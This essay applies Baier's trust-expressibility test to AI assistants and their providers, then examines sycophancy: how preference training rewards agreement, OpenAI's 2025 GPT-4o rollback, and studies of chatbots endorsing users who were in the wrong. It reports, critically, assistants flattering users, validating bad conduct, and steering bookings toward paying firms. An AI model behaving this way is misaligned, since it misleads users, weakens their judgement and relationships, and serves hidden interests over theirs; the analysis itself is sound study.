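Baier withdrew the test in a footnote to the second of her Tanner Lectures. The lecture discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams, who had asked what selfish or unselfish motives could lead people to cooperate and found few that anyone could count on. Baier thinks the question is badly put, because people do not understand motives well enough to sort them into selfish and unselfish. A parent's concern for a child could count as either. She prefers the approach of Patrick Bateson, who wrote about cooperation among lichens, sticklebacks and small birds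 called dunnocks without asking about their motives. She thinks it is more useful to ask under what conditions cooperation has begun and lasted.

In the footnote, Baier applies the same doubt to her own work. She writes that her test was unusable, "as recognized then", and that it presupposed an understanding of human motives that people do not have. It "did take self-understanding too much on trust". She grants that mysterious motives might still reassure or disillusion the other party.

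Baier later slightly exaggerated what she had recognized in 1986. At the time she called the test appropriate and thought it might be wise to save it for relationships where distrust had already begun, which is much milder than calling it unusable.

The objection is strong. Suppose a man believes he relies on his wife's love, but he actually feels secure because she has no money of her own and her family lives abroad. He has never realized this. They agree to tell each other honestly why they trust each other. He talks about her love, and she is touched. Both conclude that their marriage has passed the test, and neither has lied. They are wrong because he does not know what he relies on, and being more honest would not help him.

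However, this is a better argument against using the test than against the idea behind it. Whether his wife's trust would survive the truth does not depend on whether he can discover it. People also sometimes know quite well what they are relying on, like the wife in the same lectures who keeps her husband faithful with money and spies. Baier's doubt is about what individuals can know about their own minds, and it may apply less to a company, which has to write down many of its reasons.

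Baier herself continued to reason in this way. In the first of the two lectures she considers someone who does what others trust him to do only because he fears the consequences of being caught. "That very attitude, if known", she says, would give them a good enough reason to stop trusting him. In another footnote she says that tests of whether a norm can pass its own standard can be relevant without being sufficient. The same could reasonably be said of the expressibility test, though she does not say it.

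It is uncertain how widely Baier meant the withdrawal to be known. *Moral Prejudices* reprints the 1986 article with the test in it. Piper's chapter on Baier, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, quotes passages from the Tanner Lectures that also appear in *Moral Prejudices*. Jackson and Piper both worked from *Moral Prejudices* and discuss the test as Baier's view without mentioning that she had given it up. The footnote may not have made it into the book, or they may have overlooked it. Hertzberg, writing more than twenty years after the original article, also treats the test as her position.

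Baier later moved further from the hope that trust and knowledge could go together. In her 1992 article "Trusting People", which ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust* quotes, she wrote that only those with limited knowledge of other people can trust them. An all-knowing God therefore could not trust anybody. This does not contradict the test, which requires knowledge of one particular thing. A woman may know exactly why her friend has told her a secret without the friend knowing for certain that she will keep it.

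### Good enterprises and well-designed roles

In the Tanner Lectures, Baier says that the first thing to check is whether the enterprise that depends on the trust is a good one, though she offers no new test to replace the old one. Members of a death squad may be entirely trustworthy to each other and sensible to trust each other, but decent people will want to destroy that trust. Checking the enterprise first also deals with the case of the Mafia, which the expressibility test did not.

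Even a good enterprise may divide its work and rewards unfairly. Marriage was supposed to provide for children, but husbands exploited wives for centuries while the spouses trusted each other and were trustworthy. Some firms similarly exploit their workers behind a show of fatherly concern. Baier warns that exploitation may go unnoticed for a long time because it is "bland and friendly". Asking about fairness also deals better with the contented victim, since a wife may do far more than her share whether or not she minds. But Baier does not say what makes a division fair, and a contented wife and her critics would probably disagree about it.

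She then considers how people should decide whom to trust, and doubts that rules can settle this. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon had proposed several principles that forbid manipulating people by raising false expectations and require us to take care not to mislead others, to protect them from losses that such expectations would cause, and to keep our assurances. Baier tells a story that these principles do not cover.

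A young academic takes a job in a department that has never employed a woman before. Two married colleagues pursue her. The chairman, an old friend of both, tells her he always knew it was a mistake to appoint a young, unmarried woman, and that the men had passed her photograph around while they discussed the risk. When one of her admirers considers leaving, the chairman shouts at her in a public hall to get herself married. She resigns, the vice-chancellor persuades her to stay until the end of the year, and the chairman gives her a first edition of her favourite author as a farewell present.

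Baier asks who let this woman down. Nobody had promised her a workplace free of sexism, and she had distrusted the chairman from their first meeting, so he did not betray any personal trust. She had trusted her welcome into the university. Baier blames the chairman, as an officer of the university, and the university community. The expressibility test would not have helped her much, since it concerns what two parties rely on in each other, and she was right about the chairman from the start.

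If the institution is at fault, it makes sense to look for the remedy there. Baier's main example is government. She thinks rulers are untrustworthy largely because of their position, and that whoever designs a position also designs the pressures on its holders. The framers of the United States Constitution split power between the branches, and a later amendment limited presidents to two terms. A president has to work with Congress while the press watches him, and the historians in the National Archives remind him that others will judge him later. Baier identifies features other institutions could borrow, including more power for vulnerable people, a balance of power, a place to hear grievances and a way to amend the rules. She does not idealize the American case, which took a civil war and much civil disorder to improve.

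The historians' role resembles Pettit's argument. They influence a president because he cares what people will think of him, and everybody, including the president, knows this. Someone in a role can therefore openly make use of another person's wish for a good name, whereas the woman with the house keys had to keep quiet about it.

Roles can be designed well without watching everyone. Voters can throw out a member of Congress who takes bribes, but this does not hurt the bribers, who can bribe his successor. Stricter supervision would need supervisors, who would need supervising themselves. At some point people have to trust someone, as Americans trust Supreme Court judges, who hold office for life and largely monitor their own behaviour.

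Baier also considers how powerful people limit themselves. Parents who appoint godparents let someone else watch how they treat their child. Even a handshake briefly takes away each person's use of a hand, and people offer it to strangers whose motives they know nothing about.

Baier tentatively concludes that people should trust those who, "for whatever motives", help the less powerful and give up power over them. The parties' motives, which were the main question in the expressibility test, hardly matter here. She adds that one can judge whether trust was appropriate only case by case, and often only afterwards.

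This approach requires less self-knowledge, since it is easier to see who controls the money than why a husband feels secure. It also covers less of a relationship. A couple may have equal incomes, a fair division of work and the freedom to leave, while he counts on her being too kind to ask where he spends his evenings. No constitution will prevent this, but the test that Baier withdrew in 1991 would still detect it.

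## Applying the test to an AI assistant and the company behind it

Baier applied her test to a marriage, where it is obvious who the two parties are, but this is less obvious with an AI assistant. A woman who asks a chatbot about her mortgage sees only a text box, though both an operator and a provider may be behind it. At least two writers have applied Baier's test to technology companies, and both had trouble working out who is trusting whom.

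Carter (2020), in *Is trust between AI institutions and the public "morally rotten?"*, examines trust between the public and the large companies that develop AI. She cannot observe a company's internal discussions, so she infers what it relies on from how it behaves after it is caught doing wrong. Her example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which data about Facebook users was used to target political advertising during the 2016 American election. Facebook made some changes, but Shoshana Zuboff argued that it mostly waited for the anger to pass and counted on people to forget. If that is true, Carter says, the relationship fails Baier's test, because users who knew this would trust Facebook less.

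This is a reasonable way to find out what a company relies on, and people who learn that a company expects them to forget may well make a point of remembering. But the verdict depends on Zuboff's reading of one company's behaviour. Carter's verdict on the public is weaker. She thinks the public relies mainly on being able to hold companies liable for harm, which reduces its trust to the kind of contract Baier criticised. But this reliance passes Baier's test. She accepted that neighbours rely partly on each other's fear of arrest, and companies already know that their customers count on the courts.

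Brennan (2021), in *Trust as a Test for Unethical Persuasive Design*, applies the test to products that companies design to be habit-forming, such as social networks, video games and slot machines. In his version, a trusting relationship is immoral if we would stop trusting the other party once we learned what they do with our trust. Baier's test is narrower and concerns only what the other party relies on in us. For example, a user might stop trusting a company because it gives money to a politician she dislikes, even if the company never relied on her not knowing.

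Brennan also gives a good example of reliance that survives exposure. Someone trying to give up smoking may choose an app because its makers designed it to be habit-forming. The makers rely on his tendency to form habits, and he is glad they do. In his notes, Brennan thanks two reviewers for pointing out the problems with treating such trust as simply between designer and user, and says he does not mean that there is always one clear betrayer.

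### Who the parties are

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that users can trust both an assistant and its developers. All of them work at Google or Google DeepMind, so they are developers themselves. On their account, a user may expect either one to be competent and to be aligned with her, meaning that its values and interests fit hers. Her trust in the assistant is well placed only if the assistant is both, which requires developers with the skill and the motives to build it that way.

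Two of their examples show why it helps to separate the assistant from its developers. In one, developers adapt a medical assistant using posts from a Reddit forum where amateurs discuss illness, and it gives convincing but unsafe advice, contrary to their aims. In the other, a user thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her, but it favours airlines and hotels that paid for privileged access to her, as its developers intended.

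Manzini and her co-authors ask whether a user has good reason to trust, while Baier asks whether a relationship could survive both parties knowing what each relies on. The answers can differ. Suppose a company gives sound, honest tax advice but keeps half its customers because cancelling takes three phone calls. The customers are right to trust the advice, but the relationship may still fail Baier's test. To apply that test, we have to identify two parties who each rely on something in the other.

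The test could be applied to the user and the software. Researchers already ask people about trust in the software itself. The questionnaire in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an assistant built into a discussion platform, includes questions about whether the assistant "has my best interests in mind" and whether it is honest. Choosing this pair matches what many users feel, and it takes account of failures that nobody at the company intended, like the medical assistant's.

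*Contextual Trust* (2023) argues that people can trust machines, using the example of a Tesla with a tinted windscreen. The Tesla is waiting at a junction and signalling a right turn. A driver opposite wants to go straight on and cannot see whether a person or the Autopilot software is driving. She will act the same way in either case, so it would be odd to say that she trusts a human driver but merely relies on Autopilot. The paper adds that she is not trusting the car's designers, because they make no causal difference to this particular turn.

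That last step is hard to accept. The designers decided how the car would signal and turn at every junction, including this one, much as a provider shapes how its assistant will answer questions that nobody has asked yet. People can also act the same way for different reasons. If the car doesn't turn as it signalled, the other driver can blame the person at the wheel. If nobody is at the wheel, she will probably blame the manufacturer.

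Another argument that it is possible to trust software comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who holds that to trust something is to stop questioning it, as a climber does with her rope. *Contextual Trust* replies that it seems wrong to say an aide trusts the despot he serves to invade a neighbouring country when he has no doubt the invasion will happen but dreads it. Whichever view of the word "trust" is right, Nguyen's account does not help with Baier's test, because a rope does not rely on anything in the climber, so she has no such reliance to discover.

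Software may be in the same position as the rope. In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, Masotti sorts theories of trustworthiness into three groups. Some require the trusted party to act for the right reasons. Others require it to treat someone's reliance on it as a reason to act. A person abroad may rely on a politician to win an election, for example, but the politician does not meet this condition, because they do not, and probably should not, try harder for that person's sake. The rest require the trusted party to share the truster's values. Masotti argues that most current AI systems meet none of these conditions, though he allows that future systems might come to share our values.

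Applying the test to the user and the provider avoids this difficulty. *Contextual Trust* points out that someone who says she trusts an airline does not just mean that she trusts its employees, most of whom she will never meet. A company has purposes, its staff can learn what customers rely on, and it can change its behaviour as a result. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes people as trusting AI in a "derived sense" when they trust it through the people who designed or checked it. Nickel and Spahn, in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, distinguish trust in a persuasive technology from trust in those who design, produce and deploy it.

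This pairing has drawbacks too. The user may not know who the provider is. And some of the philosophers whom Manzini and her co-authors discuss would say that people have confidence in an organisation rather than trust. A patient can rely on a hospital without knowing its staff's motives because there are licences, professional rules and laws. On this view, people need guarantees rather than trust when the other side may have competing interests. That is sensible advice, but someone who has told an assistant about her miscarriage has already left something in the company's care, whether or not it offered guarantees.

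Another difference is that a husband relies on one woman's patience, while a provider relies on what millions of users tend to do. The provider may lose little if one of them finds out what it relies on and leaves. Whether the trust would survive therefore depends partly on how many users would stay, and the answer for one user may differ from the answer for most others.

In some products, an operator stands between the user and the provider. Manzini and her co-authors describe a problem of "many hands" in such cases. It is hard to say who should answer for harm, because the company that makes the model cannot foresee everything that other businesses will do with it, and those businesses may have no access to the model itself. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) considers more parties, arguing that using an AI system puts people in indirect relationships with its developers, the businesses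 that deploy it, lawmakers and others.

Looking at the whole chain of user, operator and provider is more realistic, but Baier's test applies to only two parties at a time. One can apply it to each pair and still miss a problem. Suppose a pharmacy puts an assistant on its website. The pharmacy assumes that the provider has trained the model not to recommend doses, and the provider assumes that the pharmacy has instructed the model not to. A customer follows the assistant's advice and takes the wrong dose. Neither company was relying on any weakness in her, and neither would have minded telling her what it assumed, so every pair passes the test.

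It is best to apply the test first to the user and the company that controls the behaviour in question. For someone who opens ChatGPT directly, that company is the provider. On a bank's website, the bank is responsible for its standing instructions to the assistant, and the provider is responsible for the model's training. The user's beliefs about the software also matter, because they are qualities of hers that a company can rely on. If she thinks the assistant is fond of her, and the company counts on that belief to keep her subscribing, the test should include it even if the software itself relies on nothing.

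### What a disclosure can reveal

A company could tell its users thousands of facts about an assistant, but most are irrelevant to Baier's test. They can be sorted into three kinds: facts about the qualities of the user that the company relies on, facts about the company's motives, and facts about competence.

The test concerns only the qualities the company relies on in its users. If the company counts on users not to read a notice, the test is whether their inattention and their relationship with the company would continue once they learned this.

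The company's motives also matter. In Baier's example of a marriage, the husband's belief that his wife's aims conflict with his own would "properly undermine" his trust. Schneier on Security's *AI and Trust* raises the same worry about internet services, calling them "double agents" that appear to work for their users while also working for their owners. If a chatbot recommends an airline, the user cannot tell whether it found the best deal or its maker took a kickback.

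Baier's shopkeeper example shows that wanting to make money does not by itself undermine trust. His customers need to know what he would do if keeping them safe became expensive. So users learn more about whether to trust a provider from what it did the last time a change was good for users but bad for revenue than from the fact that it is a business.

A user who learns that an AI assistant sometimes invents book titles should trust it less with bibliographies. But this is a fact about the assistant's competence, and an assistant can be bad at something without anyone behind it having a bad will. Baier's test checks only for bad will.

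The same fault can reveal any of the three kinds of fact, depending on why it persists. If the company is doing its best to stop the assistant inventing book titles, the fault is only a matter of competence. If the company has put off fixing it because it expects few users to look the titles up, it is relying on their inattention. If it has a fix but withholds it because the fix would slow down answers and drive away subscribers, its motives conflict with the interests of a student who needs a correct bibliography.

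Training methods and data practices therefore matter to the test only when they reveal a motive or a quality the company relies on in users. Preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, does not by itself show what a company wants from users or relies on in them. It becomes relevant if the staff notice that people rate flattery highly and leave the flattery in because users seldom recognise it. Similarly, storing conversations so that users can search them later raises no problem for the test. But if the company also trains models on those conversations and counts on most people never finding the setting that prevents this, it is relying on their inattention.

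A fall in trust after a disclosure is therefore not enough to fail the test. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, suggest that openness about how chatbots work could make people trust them less, because it would reveal how uncertain their answers are and how much personal and public data goes into them. "Ignorance can sustain trust", they write. This may be true, but a company does not rely on all of its users' ignorance. A man who watches a video of his own knee operation may feel queasy about the next one, although his surgeon never relied on him not knowing what the inside of a knee looks like.

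### What each side may rely on

Gulati and Oliver argue that trust in chatbots comes more from mental shortcuts than from proven reliability. People take fluent writing as a sign of knowledge, and they let one good impression, such as politeness, influence their view of everything else. They trust a chatbot more when it is consistent, quick and easy to use, and the lack of a face on the screen may make them less self-conscious about what they tell it. Gulati and Oliver contrast chatbots with factory machinery, whose operators learn its limits through training and formal procedures.

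They suggest thinking of chatbots as skilled salespeople whose goals are set by the organisation that deploys them, and say these goals are rarely in line with users' well-being. Their short argument draws on other people's research and does not establish this about any particular company. They also speculate that companies avoid giving chatbots faces because people would then confide less. That could be so, but a text box is also cheaper to build. A company can benefit from a bias without having planned to, so a list of biases is only a list of what companies might be relying on.

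People may also trust a chatbot because they believe it is neutral. The Prindle Institute's *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* suggests that people who think others are constantly trying to mislead them may turn to something that seems to have no intentions. It cites a study in which people believed conspiracy theories less strongly after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot may simply have given good arguments, but the suggestion is plausible. Any company that wanted to influence what the chatbot recommends would benefit from users believing it is neutral.

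Users rely on things in companies as well. The table lists likely candidates in both directions.

| Who relies on whom | Relied-on quality | How it keeps the relationship going | If the other side found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider on users | Satisfaction with useful answers | People come back because the assistant helps them | Nothing changes |
| Provider on users | Habit | People open the same assistant without comparing it with others | It depends on whether they are glad of the habit, like the man giving up smoking |
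| Provider on users | Inattention | People leave settings alone and do not check answers | Some start checking, and many probably lapse |
| Provider on users | Belief that the machine is neutral | People assume that nobody's interests affect its recommendations | The belief weakens directly, as gullibility does |
| Provider on users | Response to warm, fluent language | People sense knowledge or affection behind the words | The response often persists, even in people who know better |
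| Provider on users | Reluctance to switch | People don't want to lose saved conversations or learn a new product | Switching costs the same as before, but they may resent it and start to leave |
| Users on provider | Concern for its reputation | The company avoids scandals that would drive customers away | Nothing changes, as the company already knows |
| Users on provider | Fear of legal liability | The company avoids harm it might have to pay for | Nothing changes, as with neighbours who rely on each other's fear of arrest |
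| Users on provider | Staff's professional pride | Engineers want to build something good | The staff are pleased, but their managers can still overrule them |

The qualities that users rely on in a company mostly survive exposure, but that does not mean they protect users well. Concern for reputation and fear of lawsuits restrain a company only where users can find out about the harm, and discretion often hides it. Professional pride can lead employees to take care over things that users would never notice, but those employees may move to another company.

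People's response to warm language is a problem for the test itself, because that response may survive exposure even when exploiting it is not decent. Masotti describes research in which people were overly polite when giving feedback on a computer's performance, even though they denied believing that computers have feelings. He also quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle's account of a 2001 study of thirty children and a robot called Cog. Cog's principal developer spent about half an hour showing the children how it worked, revealing it as a long list of instructions scrolling on a screen. Within minutes they were again treating it as a playmate and competing for its attention. Adults may be harder to charm, but Masotti doubts that regularly reminding them that a chatbot has no feelings would change their responses much.

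Baier assumed that learning about one's gullibility helps to cure it. But if people respond to warm language automatically, a company can tell them that it relies on this response and go on relying on it. The relationship then passes the version of Baier's test based on whether the quality being relied on weakens once people know about the reliance. To catch such cases, one also has to ask whether people who know about the reliance accept it. Baier suggested that the trusted party should have some chance to accept or refuse the trust, and it would be useful to give the same chance to users, who usually do the trusting.

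### The procedure, with an invented example

The test for an assistant can be set out in steps:

1. Choose two parties, and say what the user is leaving in the company's care, such as her health, a secret or a decision about money.
2. List what the company relies on in the user to keep her coming back, and what she relies on in the company. Be specific. "Users don't know how the system works" is too vague, because it covers harmless ignorance as well as the kind that lets the company exploit them.
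3. Set aside facts that concern only competence, and note separately any motives that conflict with the user's interests.
4. For each relied-on quality, find out whether it weakens when the person who has it learns that the other side relies on it. This is Baier's second version of the test.
5. Find out whether the relationship continues after that person knows. This is her third version.
6. If the quality or the relationship survives, find out why. People may accept the reliance, or they may be unable to change how they respond, or have nowhere else to go.
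7. Repeat the steps in the other direction, and for any other company in the chain.

This example and its figures are invented. A company's assistant tends to flatter people, and the company has left the flattery in because flattered users return more often and rarely notice why. The company now tells 1,000 users about the flattery and why it kept it. Before the disclosure, 600 of them accepted the assistant's advice when it came with flattery, as when it told a man that his plan to leave his job and open a restaurant was inspired. Afterwards, 400 accept such advice. A month later, 900 still use the assistant.

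The company was relying on its users' susceptibility to flattery, which fell by a third once they knew this. The relationship therefore fails Baier's second version of the test, and it is bad to the extent that the company relied on this susceptibility rather than on useful answers. It appears to pass the third version, because nine out of ten users stayed.

The pass is less reassuring than it looks, because at least 200 people stopped accepting flattering advice but only 100 left. So at least 100 people stopped accepting the advice but kept using the assistant, perhaps only to translate letters. Their relationship with it has survived if that means their use of the product, but not if it means their trust in its advice, at least when the advice comes with flattery. Anyone who reports that 90% of users stayed has to say which of these they mean.

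It also matters why they stayed. Suppose that 300 of the 900 say they would leave if they could take their saved conversations with them. The product has kept these people because leaving would mean losing those conversations. Of the 400 who still accept flattering advice, some may not have believed the disclosure, some may like being flattered and see no harm in it, and others may be like the children with Cog.

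A real experiment would also need a comparison group who learned nothing. If acceptance fell from 60% to 55% in that group over the same period, the disclosure would explain only 15 of the 20 points. Ideally, the experiment would also measure acceptance of advice given without flattery. If that fell too, the disclosure may have made people suspicious of the assistant in general, and the results would be weaker evidence about flattery. The test, however, is about what would happen if people knew, so anyone applying it to a group of users has to find out or make an informed guess.

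### Do companies know what they rely on?

Baier withdrew her test on the grounds that people understand their own motives too poorly, but this objection might matter less for a company. A company has to coordinate thousands of employees, so it writes down its goals, budgets and targets. If one of its targets is the number of users who return each week, people can discover it without introspection.

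Published statements are a weak basis for this argument. Manzini and her co-authors recommend that developers publish ethical charters and make claims about their systems that are precise enough for others to check. But they note that signing up to commitments can improve a company's reputation at once, while breaking them often has few consequences. Companies may also have good reasons, such as safety, to keep some information private. Their examples of apparent betrayals of customers' trust include tobacco companies that knew what they wanted but misled people about the risks of smoking.

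Even an honest statement of aims would leave out much of the information needed to apply the test. Terms of service and mission statements, like the contracts Baier discussed, do not state what either side is relying on in the other. A company may sincerely write that it wants to help people learn without mentioning that its revenue depends on subscribers who have forgotten to cancel.

A company can also rely on something without anyone deciding to. If people rate flattering answers highly, preference training may produce a flattering assistant even though no one at the company wanted one. The staff may believe the assistant is popular because it gives good advice. They would then be much like the husband who was wrong about why he felt secure in his marriage.

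The company, however, can run experiments to find out what keeps its users. It can give some users a version of the assistant that flatters less and see whether they still come back, or make cancelling easier for some subscribers and count how many leave. A husband cannot test in this way whether his wife would stay if she had her own income. Baier's objection is therefore weaker for companies, mainly because they can run experiments and less because they write down their aims. An experiment can reveal a reliance that nobody intended, and a company that sees the result and changes nothing can no longer say that it didn't know.

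Users are in a worse position because they do not see the results. Manzini and her co-authors point out that developers know far more than users about what an assistant optimises for and what checks it has undergone. Outsiders usually have to infer what a company relies on from its public documents, its products and, as Carter did with Facebook, its behaviour after something has gone wrong.

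## Training that rewards pleasing the user

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI explained in some detail why an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or validate what they say at the expense of accuracy or the users' own good. A company that benefits from sycophancy may be relying on its users to enjoy being agreed with and to not notice where that pleasure comes from.

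### How a preference becomes a habit

A model that has only learned to continue text does not make a good assistant, so OpenAI trains it further. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers written by people or other models. Then it gives the model prompts, scores the answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores reflect several things, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. To the extent that they reflect what people like, this is preference training.

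People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so developers usually build a second model, the reward model, to imitate human judgements. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and developers adjust it until the scores predict what the raters picked. In the usual formula, if two answers score a and b, the chance that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and the chance rises as a rises relative to b.

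Suppose a man asks whether he was right to leave his brother's wedding early. One answer says he was, and the other says his brother is probably hurt. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the first, the reward model learns to score it about 0.405 higher, the natural logarithm of 60/40. Developers then tune the assistant to earn high scores. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because otherwise the assistant may learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

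Suppose the assistant gave the two answers equally often before tuning. With a penalty weight of 0.1, ideal tuning multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 57, so the assistant agrees with the man 98% of the time. With a penalty four times as heavy, it would agree 73% of the time. These figures are invented, and real training mixes many scores, but they show how a mild preference among raters can lead the assistant to give the agreeable answer almost every time. With the lighter penalty, the man rarely hears the more candid answer that 40 raters preferred.

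*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites evidence that people's ratings can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) also traces chatbots' agreeableness partly to training on human feedback. Yet in an international survey that Naveed and Fain mention, people asked what they wanted from AI most often named truthfulness.

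The two findings are compatible. A rater who wants the truth but holds a mistaken belief will sincerely mark the answer that matches that belief as more accurate. A model can therefore become sycophantic even if its raters are not vain.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By OpenAI's account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see there was a problem, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

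OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked good alone. One of them added a new score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main score, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

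It probably matters that a user pressing the buttons is judging advice about his own brother, a few seconds after reading it, while a paid rater judges advice about a stranger's brother. A thumbs-down may mean the answer was wrong or unwelcome. OpenAI calls the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

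OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some expert testers said the new version "felt" slightly off. But the company's pre-release checks didn't test for sycophancy, their results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave the users' opinion more weight than the testers' and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

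At the time of the release, OpenAI took users' approval as evidence that the model was good, but part of that approval was pleasure in being agreed with. OpenAI has known this since May 2025, so if it later left flattery in a model because users liked it, it would be knowingly relying on that pleasure.

Carter judged Facebook by what it did after a scandal, and by that measure OpenAI did fairly well. It reversed a popular update within days, published its reasons and admitted that it should have announced the change properly. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when users reacted well. But a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same once users started complaining.

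Some of the promised remedies still depend on what users like. OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and let people choose among several personalities for ChatGPT. These changes would help if people tired of flattery, or avoided it when they had a choice.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Sycophancy persisted after OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, and other companies' models have shown it too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of plainly troubling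 actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

The forum's verdict is not infallible, but the researchers got similar results when they used other people's judgements as the standard.

Naveed and Fain tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. In one set of tests, a user states an opinion and the model then picks one of two answers to a question on that subject. A model that ignored the opinion would match it about half the time. With no special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini matched it in 72% to 80% of cases, depending on the subject. The model also judged 1,591 conflicts twice, once from each side's account, and in a quarter of them it told both people that they were not in the wrong.

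The researchers then gave the model written instructions to put accuracy before agreement and to change its mind only for a good reason. In a test where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the model gave the right final answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% without the instructions. Its score on general knowledge questions hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from added knowledge.

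This affects how one classifies the fault. If a few paragraphs of instructions can remove much of the sycophancy, a company that leaves it in cannot just claim not to know how to do better. But GPT-5.4-mini is only one model, and ChatGPT users get it with OpenAI's own instructions, which may make it more or less agreeable than it was in these tests. Naveed and Fain also found a drawback to the instructions when they let people talk to the model.

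### What people think of an assistant that agrees with them

In the researchers' first experiment, 200 Americans discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The versions differed only in their instructions. On five-point scales, people rated the version told to put accuracy first 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the version with no special instructions. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful, although its instructions told it to be respectful. Versions whose instructions made them more sycophantic scored no better than the one with no special instructions.

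These results would give a company no reason to make its assistant more flattering, but some reason not to make it less so. The reason not to make it less flattering may be weaker than it looks, because the accuracy-first version may have been colder as well as more candid, and Naveed and Fain say they cannot separate the two.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of their behaviour. Those whose chatbot took their side were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 75% of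 those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the rest.

Almost any assistant would be more pleasant than one that tells its user off. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, therefore included a neutral chatbot with the same instructions about tone. They had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and then choose one to keep talking to. People chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

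Long-term satisfaction does not seem to correct for this, at least over three weeks. In another of their experiments, 1,364 people either talked to one of the three chatbots about personal matters every other day or, in a comparison group, talked to none. Those with the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it and kept rating it as more helpful than others rated the neutral one. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends or family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral chatbot were (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). People may tire of flattery after a year, but over these three weeks, a company that measured only satisfaction with the chatbot would have seen no problem.

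People notice that a flattering chatbot agrees with them, and tend to conclude that it has good judgement. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, who saw chatbots that shared their views as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. The woman who hears that she was right to stop speaking to her sister knows that the assistant agreed with her, but thinks it did so because she was right.

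### Telling people about the flattery

Baier expected gullibility to weaken once people learned that someone was relying on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner throughout the conversation. The first banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong. The third also said that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

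Merely learning that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not change how understood and cared for people felt, and they did not reliably make people less sure that they had been right or more willing to make amends.

The researchers conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot without changing its influence on them. A safer conclusion is that the warnings had little effect on either people's trust in the chatbot or their certainty that they were right. The warnings reduced that certainty by about 0.08 or 0.09 of a standard deviation, which could be chance, but the margin of error also allows for a reduction of about 0.2, as large as the fall in trust.

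Other experiments had similar results. Marvel and Ju, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that warnings did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident about politics. In one of Cheng's experiments, people who believed a reply came from an AI trusted its source less than people who believed it came from a human being, but the flattery influenced them just as much. These studies are not fully independent, because several researchers worked on more than one of them and the quarrels they used were similar.

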